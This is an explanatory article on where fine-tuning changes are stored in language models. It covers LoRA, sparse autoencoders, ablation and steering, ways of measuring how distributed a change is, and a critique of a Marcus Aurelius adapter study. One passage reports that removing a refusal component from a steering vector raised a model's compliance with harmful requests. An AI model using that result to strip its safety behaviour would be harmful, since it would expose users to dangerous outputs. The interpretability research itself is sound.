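# Where Fine-Tuning Changes Are Stored in Language Models: Many Weak Features or a Few Readable Ones

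## Fine-tuning, features and the question of where the change is stored

Fine-tuning is further training of a language model that has already learned from a large body of general text. The extra data are usually narrow (one author's prose, worked arithmetic problems, examples of refusing harmful requests), and afterwards the model writes in a new style, does some task better or responds to users differently. Establishing what changed inside the model to produce the new behaviour is much harder than observing that behaviour, and researchers disagree about what form the answer should take.

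In *Inside a Fine-Tuned Language Model*, Blackwell describes a model fine-tuned on translations of Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations* that use "do not" instead of "don't". An interpretability tool identified a component of the model, called a "feature", that clearly tracks this avoidance of contractions and is active only after fine-tuning. But when Blackwell and a collaborator, John Holman, set the feature to zero, the model's predictions barely changed. Either the change in style is stored elsewhere, or deleting one feature is a poor way to find it.

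### What fine-tuning alters

A language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. The list for a given token at a given layer is called an activation. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) examines Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model with 26 layers and activations 1,152 numbers long. Each activation can be treated as a vector, an arrow in a space of 1,152 dimensions, which lets us describe directions in that space and how far the activation extends along each. After the last layer, the model multiplies the activation by the unembedding matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more likely the model is to produce it next.

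The model computes new activations for every text. Its weights, the numbers in the matrices that do the computing, stay the same from one text to the next, and they are what training changes. In supervised fine-tuning, the most common kind, the developer supplies prompts $x_i$ with desired responses $y_i$ and adjusts the weights $\theta$ to minimise

$$-\sum_i \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i),$$

which amounts to making the desired responses more probable. Nothing in this objective mentions activations; they change because the weights do. To see by how much, a researcher can run the same sentence through the base model (the model before the extra training) and the fine-tuned one, and subtract the first activation from the second at the same layer and token. Chopra works from this difference vector, and so does Prasanth K (2026), in *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*.

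Full fine-tuning can alter every weight in the model. A cheaper method, now very common, is low-rank adaptation or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. It leaves each original weight matrix $W$ frozen and trains a small addition beside it. Where the base model would compute $Wx$ from an input $x$, the adapted model computes

$$y = Wx + BAx.$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, where the rank $r$ is far smaller than $d$ or $k$. In practice, a constant also scales the added term. $A$ starts random and $B$ starts at zero, so the product $BA$ is zero and training begins from exactly the base model.

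In the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, an attention matrix of 12,288 rows and columns has about 151 million weights, while a rank-4 adapter for it has 98,304. Hu and colleagues adapted two such matrices per layer at that rank, which reduced the file stored for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

The rank is easiest to understand at $r = 1$, where $B$ is a single column $b$ and $A$ is a single row $a$. The adapter then multiplies $b$ by one number, the dot product of $a$ with the input, so it detects one direction in the input and adds another to the output in proportion. A rank-$r$ adapter does this for $r$ pairs of directions and sums the results. Hu and colleagues found that rank 1 was already competitive on two benchmark datasets, but they did not expect such a small rank to work for every task. They thought a likely exception was a task in a different language from the one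 the model was trained on.

LoRA stores the weight change from fine-tuning in the product $BA$. Adding $BA$ to $W$ gives the fine-tuned model, and subtracting it restores the base model. But a hundred thousand unlabelled numbers per matrix do not explain why the model now writes like a Stoic. Researchers want to know which of the things the model represents in its activations have changed, and which of those changes affect the output.

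### From neurons to features

The obvious unit to inspect is the neuron, a single entry in one of these lists of numbers. Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, but *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) reports that most are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to apparently unrelated inputs. It would therefore be hard to say what most of the neurons changed by fine-tuning represent.

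One hypothesis about the cause is superposition. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to one another, but it has room for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. A model could therefore give each concept its own direction and represent many more concepts than it has neurons, with some interference between them. The interference stays low only if few concepts are present at any one token, which is roughly true of text. Each neuron would then contribute to many concepts, because each concept's direction involves many neurons.

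A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that tries to recover those directions. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained such networks on millions of activations from small language models. Later versions differ in detail, but all of them rewrite an activation $h$ as a weighted sum:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i z_i d_i.$$

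Here $b$ is a constant vector, each $d_i$ is a direction that the autoencoder has learned, and $z_i$ is a single number, never negative, for how strongly that direction is present on the token at hand. A feature is one such direction together with its strength. The set of all the directions is the dictionary, and it is much larger than the activation is long: for Gemma's 1,152 numbers, Chopra uses dictionaries of between 16,384 and 262,144 features. On any given token nearly all the $z_i$ are zero. Training brings this about by minimising two things at once,

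$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|,$$

where $\hat h$ is the weighted sum above. The first term penalises a bad copy of the activation and the second penalises using many features to make it.

The constant $\lambda$, which has to be chosen, sets the balance between accuracy and sparsity. When Cunningham and colleagues varied it, the two traded off smoothly, with no kink. They took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to break up a model's activations. So a finding like "fine-tuning added fifteen features" always depends partly on the dictionary.

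Researchers name features after the text on which they are active. Cunningham and colleagues automated the naming. GPT-4 read passages on which a feature was strongly active and wrote a description, and a second model used that description to predict the feature's activity on other passages. The feature's score was the correlation between its predicted and actual activity. The first five features in one of their dictionaries scored between −0.11 and 0.57. The highest-scoring one responded to the number 5 and, more weakly, to personal names. By this measure, features were on average much more readable than neurons, at least in the earlier layers. But the score measures only how well the description predicts when a feature is active, not what the model does with the feature.

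The weighted sum never equals the activation exactly. The remainder, $\varepsilon = h - \hat h$, is the reconstruction error, and it can contain information that the model uses. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activations at one layer of Pythia-70M (a very small research model) with their reconstructions, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 25 to 40. A dictionary trained only on the base model's activations also cannot learn a direction that first appears during fine-tuning, so an important change may end up in the error rather than in any of the dictionary's features.

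### Testing what a feature does

To ablate a feature, researchers set it to zero, or to a reference value such as its average, on some text, then run the rest of the model and measure how the output changes. Cunningham and colleagues found a feature that is active on apostrophes. Ablating it mainly lowered the logit of the token "s", as expected if the model uses the feature to continue words like "let's". A similar ablation of the contraction feature in the Marcus Aurelius model had almost no effect on the output.

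Steering is the reverse of ablation. The researcher adds a direction to the activations, often at far more than its natural strength, and looks at what the model then writes. The best-known example is Golden Gate Claude, from 2024. RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* recounts that the AI company Anthropic amplified one internal feature of its model Claude and made the result public for a day, and that the model brought the Golden Gate Bridge into nearly everything it wrote. Ablation tests whether a behaviour depends on a feature, while steering tests whether the feature can produce the behaviour, so a feature can pass either test and fail the other.

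The logit lens estimates which tokens a feature promotes without running the model. It multiplies the feature's direction by the unembedding matrix, as if that direction were the final activation, and lists the tokens with the highest scores. For one feature in the last layer of Pythia-70M, the top tokens were all variants of the closing parenthesis. The list is fairly accurate for a last-layer feature because only the unembedding follows. For a feature in a middle layer, the method skips all the later layers, so the list is closer to an informed guess.

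### Local and distributed representation

The contrast between a change in one place and a change spread over many predates language models. It comes from connectionism, the research programme that set out to model thinking as activity in networks of simple units. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) calls the most straightforward scheme, with one computing element for each entity, a local representation. It contrasts this with distributed representations, in which each entity is a pattern over many units and each unit belongs to many patterns. Distributed schemes withstand damage better, which LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* attributes to their use of many units for each item. Removing one of several hundred units has little effect, whereas a local scheme loses an entity when its only unit is removed.

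Whether something counts as distributed depends on the units used to describe it. A concept spread over hundreds of neurons may be a single feature in the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder, which is designed to find such features. For fine-tuning, the relevant units are features, so a change is local if a few features carry it and distributed if very many each carry a small share. Ablating features one at a time will leave a distributed change almost intact, even if those features together account for all of it.

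### Two pictures of the change

Suppose one dictionary serves for both models, and write a prime for values in the fine-tuned one. The difference vector then splits into parts:

$$h' - h = \sum_{\text{shared}} (z'_i - z_i)\, d_i \;+\; \sum_{\text{new}} z'_j d_j \;+\; (\varepsilon' - \varepsilon).$$

The first sum runs over features that were already active in the base model and are now stronger or weaker. The second runs over features that only the fine-tuned model activates. The last term is the remainder that the dictionary's features don't account for.

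On one view, fine-tuning adds a few new features, each of which a person can read, so the second sum is the one that matters. This is plausible because fine-tuning often trains behaviour that was of little use in the base model, such as a fixed archaic register or a policy on which requests to refuse, and a dedicated direction is a simple way to supply it. Crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders trained on two models at once, have yielded features with no direction in the base model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier work took these to be concepts introduced during fine-tuning. If this view is right, ablating the new features should remove the new behaviour, steering the base model with them should produce it, and an auditor could check a fine-tuned model by reading a short list of them.

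On the rival view, most of the change is in the first sum. A base model has already been trained on Stoic prose, legal boilerplate and rude forum posts, and has features for all of them. Fine-tuning uses far less computation than the original training did, so the easiest change is to turn many existing features up or down a little. Blackwell makes this argument about the Marcus Aurelius model. Hu and colleagues had leaned the same way when they compared adapters with the GPT-3 weights beneath them and concluded that an adapter "amplifies some features that are already in W", though by features they meant directions of a weight matrix, not features in a dictionary. If this view is right, ablating any single feature has little effect, and the behaviour goes away only when a researcher resets many features together. More researchers probably expect this than the alternative, but Minder and colleagues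 wrote that "conclusive evidence for this claim remains elusive".

A low-rank weight change is compatible with both many weak feature changes and a few readable ones, although people have drawn opposite conclusions from low rank. A rank-4 adapter can add only four directions to a matrix's output, but those directions need not line up with individual features. In 1,152 dimensions, two random directions have a typical cosine of about 0.03 (where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle), so a single added direction overlaps slightly with almost every feature in a dictionary of tens of thousands and can shift many of them at once.

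The two pictures are compatible. In *The Pattern Holds*, Blackwell distinguishes features that an adapter reuses from the base model from those it learns for the task, and allows for both in the same adapter, in proportions that depend on the task. Neither picture explains much about the last term of the sum, the reconstruction error. If much of the change from fine-tuning is in that error, it will not show up as a new feature or a reweighted old one.

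## Four meanings of "distributed" and how each is measured

Researchers who call the change from fine-tuning distributed can mean that many weights changed, that the difference vectors span many dimensions, that many dictionary features shifted, or that many features each contribute a little to the new behaviour. Each meaning needs its own measurement, and the same model can be distributed by one measurement and not by another, but people often take evidence for one meaning as evidence for another. Of the four, only the last would explain the Marcus Aurelius result, where ablating a readable feature barely changed the predictions.

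### How many weights change

The simplest measure is the share of weights whose values differ after training. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared public models before and after each stage of training. They found that supervised fine-tuning changed 85–94% of weights, while reinforcement learning, which trains on scores or preferences instead of example answers, changed 4–31.5%.

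Part of that gap comes from rounding. These models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format too coarse to register a change smaller than about 1/256 of the weight. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that at each step of reinforcement learning about 99% of weights had a non-zero gradient, yet about 99% kept the same bfloat16 value. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, recounted the changed weights with a tolerance proportional to each weight's size and found 36–92% unchanged for reinforcement learning and 0.6–18.8% for supervised fine-tuning. Most of the apparent sparsity disappeared when they raised the learning rate. The contrast between the two kinds of training remains, but the percentages depend partly on the number format.

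The share of changed weights is also a poor guide to the number of dimensions an update affects. A rank-1 adapter adds $b_i a_j$ to the weight in row $i$ and column $j$, which changes nearly every weight in the matrix but adds only a single direction to the output. Conversely, changing only the 12,288 weights on the diagonal of a GPT-3 attention matrix would touch less than 0.01% of it but could alter the output in all 12,288 dimensions. Similarly, Mukherjee and colleagues found that the sparse updates from reinforcement learning had more than 99% of the maximum possible rank.

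### How many dimensions the difference vectors span

To count dimensions, take the difference vectors for many tokens and stack them as the rows of a matrix $D$. Singular value decomposition writes this matrix as

$$D = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top,$$

where the $v_i$ are directions in activation space at right angles to one another, each $u_i$ records how far each token moved along $v_i$, and the singular values $\sigma_i$ run from largest to smallest. The share of the variance on the top direction is $\sigma_1^2 / \sum_i \sigma_i^2$. If it is close to 1, nearly all the difference vectors point along one line.

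Chopra computed this share for four versions of Gemma 3 1B, fine-tuned on arithmetic, refusal, tool use and inference between sentences. The top direction held 68–89% of the variance at layer 7 but only 17–33% at layer 22, so the same fine-tuned model looks concentrated or spread out depending on the layer.

A related measure is effective rank, the smallest number of directions that together account for a chosen share of the variance. In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) and fitted a linear map from the activations before training to those after. After supervised fine-tuning, the effective rank of the change was 1 throughout the first ten layers and peaked around layer 20. The top direction predicted whether the model would refuse, and some smaller ones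 tracked features such as role-play and hypothetical framing.

Neither method detects a shift that is identical on every token, even though that is the most concentrated change possible. Chopra subtracts the average difference vector before decomposing the rest, and Pan and colleagues decompose the matrix of their fitted map but leave out its constant term. Detecting a constant shift would require running the decomposition without centring or reporting the average separately.

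Share of variance is also a poor guide to share of effect. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) decomposed weight updates from reinforcement learning in the same way. They kept only the top component of each matrix's update, scaled it up to the size of the full update, and added it to the base model. This recovered about 99% of the reasoning performance on average. Supervised fine-tuning needed many more components.

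Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, found that this component holds only a small part of the update's total size and has too little effect without the scaling. When they discarded the rest of the update, four of the five models they tested lost about four points on a safety benchmark, while the fifth, whose training had included supervised fine-tuning, gained 21. They conclude that the smaller components maintain abilities other than reasoning. That may be right, but the scaling also makes one direction much stronger than training did, which could cause some of the loss by itself.

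### How many features shift

To count shifted features, run both models on the same text, pass both sets of activations through one sparse autoencoder, and count the features whose average strength moved by more than some threshold $\delta$:

$$N_\delta = \#\{\, i : |\overline{z'_i - z_i}| > \delta \,\}.$$

The bar is an average over tokens. The count depends on the dictionary, the threshold and the text, so it means little unless all three are reported.

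In Chopra's results, a feature-level measure gives a very different picture from one on raw activations. The cosine between base and fine-tuned activations never fell below 0.96, while the cosine between their lists of feature strengths fell as low as 0.557. Chopra reads the high figure as a sign that fine-tuning leaves the activations largely undisturbed, but 0.96 is a bigger change than it sounds. If the two activations have equal length, the difference between them is $\sqrt{2 - 2(0.96)} \approx 0.28$ times as long as either. The low figure probably overstates the change, because these autoencoders set a feature to zero whenever it falls below a learned threshold, so a slight change in the activations can switch a feature fully on or off.

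Chopra also reports totals of "flipped" features, which a push along a leading direction turns on or off. For refusal training, the totals are 30 at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22, which Chopra takes as evidence that safety training acts unusually early in the model. But the method retrieves the ten most-flipped features for each direction it examines, and every total with the largest dictionary is exactly ten times the number of directions. These totals therefore reflect the number of directions and don't measure how many features shifted.

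### How many features contribute to the behaviour

A feature can shift without affecting the output, so the claim about contributions needs an intervention. Let $m$ be a score for the new behaviour, such as the log-probability of "do not" over "don't". Keep the fine-tuned strengths for a set $S$ of features, reset all the others to their base-model strengths on the same token, and compute

$$R(S) = \frac{m(S) - m_{\text{base}}}{m_{\text{fine-tuned}} - m_{\text{base}}}.$$

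Adding features to $S$ in order of effect gives a curve of behaviour recovered against the number of features used. The change is local in that dictionary if three features bring the curve to 0.9, and distributed if it takes three thousand. If the reconstruction error stays at its fine-tuned value and carries part of the change, the curve starts above zero before any features are added.

Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, used a ratio of this form, with zero in place of base-model strengths, to study how Gemma 1 2B learns a task from examples in its prompt. About 500 nodes (a node is one feature at one type of token position) recovered 0.6 of the performance on average. Here too the number of nodes depends on which layers are searched, since they needed 10–60 nodes when they ablated only in layers 11 and 12.

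A similar-looking curve, easily confused with this one, has activation variance on the vertical axis. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) gives one for activations on a task where the model has to complete a sentence with the right name. The strongest feature on each input explained 25% of the variance, the ten strongest explained 84% and the twenty strongest explained 95%. The fifteen features that the paper interpreted as carrying name information explained only 30.7%. These percentages measure how much of the activation a set of features can rebuild. If a small part of the activation determined the answer, the curve would not show it.

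The participation ratio summarises the spread of contributions in one number. If ablating feature $i$ alone changes the output by $e_i$, then

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i e_i\right)^2}{\sum_i e_i^2}.$$

With $n$ equal effects of size $e$, this ratio is $(ne)^2 / (ne^2) = n$, and if a single feature has all the effect, it is 1. It therefore measures the effective number of contributors. Effects of opposite sign would cancel in the numerator, so absolute values are safer. *A Hidden Semantic Bottleneck in Conditional Embeddings of Diffusion Transformers* (2026) uses them for the coordinates of embeddings in image generators.

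The participation ratio gives large effects a lot of weight. If one feature has an effect of 1.0 and a hundred others have 0.01 each, the small ones supply half the total, but the ratio is $2^2/1.01 \approx 4$, so the whole curve is worth plotting. The ratio can be read as a division of the total only if the single-feature effects add up to the effect of ablating all the features together, which is also worth checking.

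Authors also apply the same formula to other quantities. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), which cites Bell and Dean (1970) for the formula, uses the variances of text embeddings along different directions as the $e_i$, so the result is a count of dimensions. A participation ratio of 100 might therefore mean a hundred dimensions or a hundred contributing features.

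### A hundred features in one direction

A small example shows how far apart these counts can be. Let $f_1, \dots, f_{100}$ be feature directions of length 1, all at right angles, and suppose fine-tuning adds the same vector to the activation on every token:

$$u = 0.1 f_1 + 0.1 f_2 + \dots + 0.1 f_{100}.$$

The squared length of $u$ is $100 \times 0.1^2 = 1$, so $u$ is a unit vector. Suppose the output is a single logit that depends linearly on the activation's component along $u$, with slope 2.0. Adding $u$ to the activation then raises the logit by 2.0, which is the whole effect of the fine-tuning.

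Ablating $f_1$ removes $0.1 f_1$ from the activation. The part of this that lies along $u$ has length $0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$, so the logit falls by $2.0 \times 0.01 = 0.02$. The same holds for every other feature. A researcher who calls a feature causally inert when its effect is below 0.05 would test all hundred, find all hundred inert, and perhaps conclude that the dictionary had missed the change. But the effects add up to $100 \times 0.02 = 2.0$, the entire change. Any three of the features ablated together would cross the threshold. The participation ratio is

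$$\frac{2.0^2}{100 \times 0.02^2} = \frac{4}{0.04} = 100,$$

and the curve of behaviour recovered is a straight line that needs 80 features to reach 0.8.

Yet every difference vector is $u$, so the matrix of difference vectors has rank 1, and removing the direction $u$ removes the whole effect. If another dictionary contained $u$ as one of its features, the participation ratio in that dictionary would be 1, even though the model and its behaviour would be the same.

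In a different hundred-feature change, each feature is active on a separate 1% of the tokens, at strength 1, and raises the logit of a different word by 2.0.

| | Same vector on every token | Each feature on its own tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Features that shift | 100 | 100 |
| Average effect of ablating one feature | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Participation ratio of those effects | 100 | 100 |
| Variance on the top direction, without centring | 100% | 1% |
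| Largest effect of one ablation on any token | 0.02 | 2.0 |
| Average effect left after removing the best single direction | 0 | 1.98 |

The singular values and the effects on individual tokens distinguish these two models, but the feature count, the average ablation and the participation ratio do not. Although every feature in the second model is decisive where it is active, averaging over all the text makes it seem to have no effect.

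So a low-rank change can involve many features. But a change in only a few features must have low rank. If only $n$ features change, and the dictionary reproduces the activations well, the difference vectors lie in the space spanned by $n$ directions and have rank at most $n$. A one-dimensional change might therefore need one feature or a thousand, and a fifty-dimensional change needs at least fifty. For example, some adapters act almost like one added vector, and researchers have rebuilt a direction that controls refusal from 64 dictionary features.

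In the example, some single direction must carry all of the effect, as it does whenever the output is a single number that depends linearly on the activation. Language models have many outputs and their later layers are not linear, so we need an experiment to find out whether such a direction exists.

### Why a difference vector can't simply go through a sparse autoencoder

Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) showed in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* why it is misleading to pass a vector like $u$ through a sparse autoencoder and read off the features. They studied steering vectors, each of which is the average difference between a model's activations on two contrasting sets of prompts. Although this subtraction is within one model rather than between two, both problems they found should also apply to difference vectors.

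An autoencoder computes its feature strengths with an encoder,

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}),$$

where $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero and the constant $b_{\text{enc}}$ suits the activations it was trained on. A difference of two activations is much shorter than an activation, so the constant swamps it. Mayne and colleagues took a steering vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) from layer 14 of Gemma 2 2B. The encoder gave its top feature a strength of 95.04. They then put in a vector of zeros, which contains no information at all, and the same feature came out at 89.06, with 35.94 for the runner-up against 36.34 before. Vectors for six other behaviours had the same top feature as well.

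Lengthening the vector doesn't solve this. Ordinary activations contain components that are present whatever the text, and the encoder adds a constant to offset them. That top feature, for instance, has a constant of 86.20 because normal activations extend far in the negative direction along it. Subtracting one activation from another cancels these components, but the encoder still adds the constant. The base and fine-tuned models presumably share most of these components too, so subtracting one model's activation from the other's would have the same result.

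The other problem is that the encoder cannot give negative coefficients, which a decomposition of the difference needs when fine-tuning weakens a feature. Among the 100 features that differed most between the two sets of prompts, between 44 and 58 had negative differences, depending on the behaviour. This limit can also produce false positives. One feature was strong on the prompts without corrigibility, so the steering vector pointed away from it. A second feature, with a cosine of −0.82 to the first, was hardly ever active on either set of prompts, but the encoder gave it a positive coefficient because it points in nearly the opposite direction to the first.

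Mayne and colleagues suggest encoding the two activations separately and then subtracting the feature strengths, so that the encoder's inputs are ordinary activations and the differences can be negative. The count of shifted features also subtracts after encoding, in the term $z'_i - z_i$. This method introduces two reconstruction errors instead of one, and Mayne and colleagues had not yet tested it when they proposed it. One can also skip the encoder and fit a sparse combination of the dictionary's directions to the vector itself, as *Line of Sight* (2025) does for models that take both images and text.

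*Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) trains a new dictionary on the differences themselves. It pairs activations from two datasets, subtracts them, and trains an autoencoder with only 16 features on the results, so that differences are its normal input. For unsafe minus safe answers, some of the learned features corresponded to refusing the request. A single difference vector can therefore be a mixture whose components partly cancel, as the average "unsafe" vector was here. At one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, steering with that vector scored 0.057 on a benchmark of compliance with harmful requests, and removing a refusal component raised the score to 0.352. In the other three settings the score rose much less, to 0.084 at most.

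Kharlapenko and colleagues encountered the encoder problem with task vectors. A task vector is the average activation at the arrow in prompts like "hot → cold, big → small, fast →", and adding it to a prompt with no examples makes the model do the task. When they passed these vectors directly through an autoencoder, it produced more than ten features on average, most of them irrelevant, and the reconstruction steered the model less well than the original. Fitting the dictionary's directions to the vector didn't produce a short list of features that kept the effect either.

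What worked was to optimise for the effect. Their method, task vector cleaning, starts from the encoder's coefficients $\theta$, steers the model with the vector they produce, and adjusts them to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda \sum_i |\theta_i|,$$

where the first term is the model's prediction loss on the task and the second is the usual sparsity penalty. Across several models and dictionaries, this cut the number of active features by 50–80% with little loss of effect. Many of the remaining features were readable. One for antonyms is active on the "and" in "hot and cold", just before the opposite arrives.

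The same task vector therefore breaks into a long, noisy list of features if the coefficients come from the encoder, or a short, readable one if they come from a search for coefficients that preserve the behaviour. However, the cleaned vector often did better on the task than the original, so the short list might describe a way of producing the behaviour that differs from how the original vector produced it.

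## The Marcus Aurelius adapter: readable features with little effect

The contraction feature comes from a 2026 study of a single adapter. Blackwell and Holman used LoRA to fine-tune Llama 3.2 3B, a small open-weight model from Meta, on text by and about Marcus Aurelius. Part of the text was archaic English translation of the *Meditations* ("If thou canst but withdraw conceit and opinion"), and part was modern commentary on the same philosophy in ordinary prose. They mixed the two to tell changes in style from changes in subject matter. They ran 779 passages, which they call chunks, through the base and fine-tuned models and compared the activations at layers 16 and 22 of 28.

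They concluded that the readable features that appear with fine-tuning have very little effect, and that most of the adaptation comes from reweighting hundreds of features the base model already had. The evidence for the first claim is fairly good, at least at layer 22. They mostly inferred the second from what the first leaves unexplained, and one of their own measurements seems to be evidence against it.

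### Swapping the dictionaries

Blackwell and Holman began by training two sparse autoencoders, one on the base model's activations and one on the fine-tuned model's. If the two models use the same features, either dictionary should copy the fine-tuned activations about equally well. The measure of how far this fails is a ratio:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{\text{error of the base model's dictionary on } h'}{\text{error of the fine-tuned model's own dictionary on } h'}$$

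A gap of 1 would mean the base dictionary works just as well. The gap was 5.01 at layer 22 and 5.20 at layer 16. The swapped dictionary did worse on every one of the 779 chunks. Across four training runs with different random seeds, the gap had a standard deviation of only 0.078.

Archaic chunks had a gap of 6.86 and modern ones 4.35. Blackwell considers the second number more important because the modern commentary contains no archaic English, so the gap there should mean that fine-tuning changed how the model represents the philosophy as well as the style. Within the archaic chunks, the gap still varied about tenfold, and passages with high gaps had more of Marcus's distinctive vocabulary. For example, "universe" appeared in 16% of the high-gap passages and in none of the low-gap ones.

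The 4.35 gap can't be read as a measure of philosophy, because every chunk is about philosophy. If a recipe or a football report also had a gap of around 4, the number would reflect something that fine-tuning does to all text. The simplest candidate is a constant shift, in which the adapter adds roughly the same vector to every activation. The fine-tuned model's own dictionary could absorb that vector into its constant term $b$, but the base dictionary would have the wrong constant and do worse on every chunk, whatever its topic. The tenfold variation among archaic chunks suggests that a constant shift doesn't explain the whole gap, but it could explain a large part of it.

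The ratio also doesn't show how accurate either copy is. An error that rises from 1% to 5% of the activation's variance gives a gap of 5, and so does one that rises from 10% to 50%, although the second is a far bigger failure. This matters because the dictionaries were trained on so little data. Blackwell describes the 12,000-feature Marcus dictionary as 6.5 times larger than its number of training examples, which implies about 1,850 activation vectors, whereas Cunningham and colleagues had used millions. With several features available for each example, an autoencoder could memorise its training set. Its error on those activations would be tiny, and the ratio would be large for reasons that have little to do with fine-tuning.

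The gap is repeatable across the four seeds, but they can't show how large it would have been without any fine-tuning. To measure that, we would need to train two dictionaries on different samples of the base model's own activations and swap them in the same way. We have some reason to expect this baseline to matter, since researchers working with other models have found that base-model dictionaries often transfer well.

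### Fifteen dedicated features

Next, the two researchers trained a crosscoder, a single dictionary of features for both models, and compared which features were active in each model. Of its 12,000 features, about 300 were active at either layer on this text. At layer 22, 15 of them were dedicated features, active almost exclusively in the fine-tuned model.

Several of these features were easy to read with the logit lens. The top tokens for the contraction feature, 10347, were the first halves of contractions ("shouldn", "isn", "hasn" and "wouldn"), and Blackwell interpreted it as a detector of contraction avoidance. The top tokens for feature 1168 included "freedom", "holiness" and "equanimity".

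They then set each of the 15 to zero in turn and measured how the model's predictions changed. This is a reasonable way to undo what fine-tuning did to a dedicated feature, because the feature's strength in the base model is close to zero. Only two of the 15 made a meaningful difference. Feature 1168 had the largest effect, reaching 0.219 on its most affected chunk. Feature 10347 was among the 13 whose removal changed almost nothing.

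It is uncertain whether feature 10347 is correctly labeled as a feature for avoiding contractions. The logit lens normally lists the tokens that a direction makes more likely, which would mean that the feature promotes "shouldn", the opposite of what its label implies. The list may instead show tokens that the direction suppresses, or the feature may mark places where a contraction would fit and later layers prevent it. A narrower test would remove the feature and measure whether "do not" or "don't" gains probability, using only the positions where both are possible. Averaging over all the tokens in a chunk would dilute even a strong effect at those few positions.

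At layer 16, by contrast, at least half of the six dedicated features had a causal effect. Blackwell counts three in the talk and four in the follow-up article. Four is probably the better number, because a correction to the article dated 24 March 2026 replaced figures affected by an error in the analysis pipeline. The strongest was feature 9868, which was active on 276 chunks, peaked at 0.207, and mostly affected words such as "retire", "peace" and "unconquered". So "readable features do little" describes layer 22 much better than layer 16. Blackwell also sees a division by depth, with the practice of Stoicism at layer 16 and its principles at layer 22, but five or six features with measurable effects are weak evidence for this.

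The size of these effects is hard to judge because the article reports them as a "causal delta" without defining the unit, and neither account gives the figure for removing the whole adapter. An effect of 0.2 is negligible if the adapter's total effect is 20 but substantial if the total is 0.5. A small total is plausible. Blackwell's *The Internal–Output Decorrelation* reports later experiments on Llama models of three sizes, in which fine-tuning on the *Meditations* barely changed the outputs of the 3-billion-parameter model. Those runs used 50 training steps and may not match the original adapter. But if the original adapter also had a small effect overall, nearly every feature would appear to do almost nothing, including any that produced most of the adapter's effect.

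Another training run might not find feature 10347 at all. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) cites work by Paulo and Belrose in which sparse autoencoders trained from different random seeds learned mostly different features. It reports a similar result for transcoders, which are related networks that imitate a layer's computation. In a transcoder with a million features, only about 22,000 reappeared when the researchers changed the seed. Blackwell reports that the gap is stable across four seeds, but it can be stable even if the individual features aren't.

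### From the gap to reweighting

The dedicated features can't explain all of the change, because the gap is large even where they are inactive. On 78% of the modern chunks, none of the 15 dedicated features at layer 22 was active, yet the average gap on those chunks was nearly five. Blackwell infers that the rest of the change is in the shared features, which fine-tuning strengthens or weakens. According to the talk, dedicated features explain about 35% of the variance in the gap, and the reweighting of shared features explains the other 65%.

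(The figures fit together oddly. If the gap averages nearly five on 78% of modern chunks and 4.35 on all of them, the remaining 22% must average something like 2.5. Modern chunks with dedicated features would then have smaller gaps than chunks without them. The two numbers may be different kinds of average.)

The inference seems right that something changed on those chunks and that the 15 dedicated features can't be responsible. But it doesn't follow that shared features are. The difference vector splits into changes in shared features, contributions from new features, and a change in the reconstruction error. Ruling out the new features means the change could still come from the shared features, the reconstruction error, or both.

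The gap is also hard to explain by reweighting, which changes the strengths $z_i$ of existing features but not their directions $d_i$. A good base dictionary contains those directions, so it should be able to rebuild the fine-tuned activation with different strengths, and the gap should stay near 1. A gap of nearly five on chunks with no dedicated features suggests instead that the base dictionary lacks something, such as a constant shift or new directions that the joint dictionary failed to pick out. However, a dictionary trained on fewer than 2,000 examples may well fail on any unfamiliar combination of strengths, even if its directions are right. In that case, the gap reflects the dictionary's limits more than the effects of fine-tuning.

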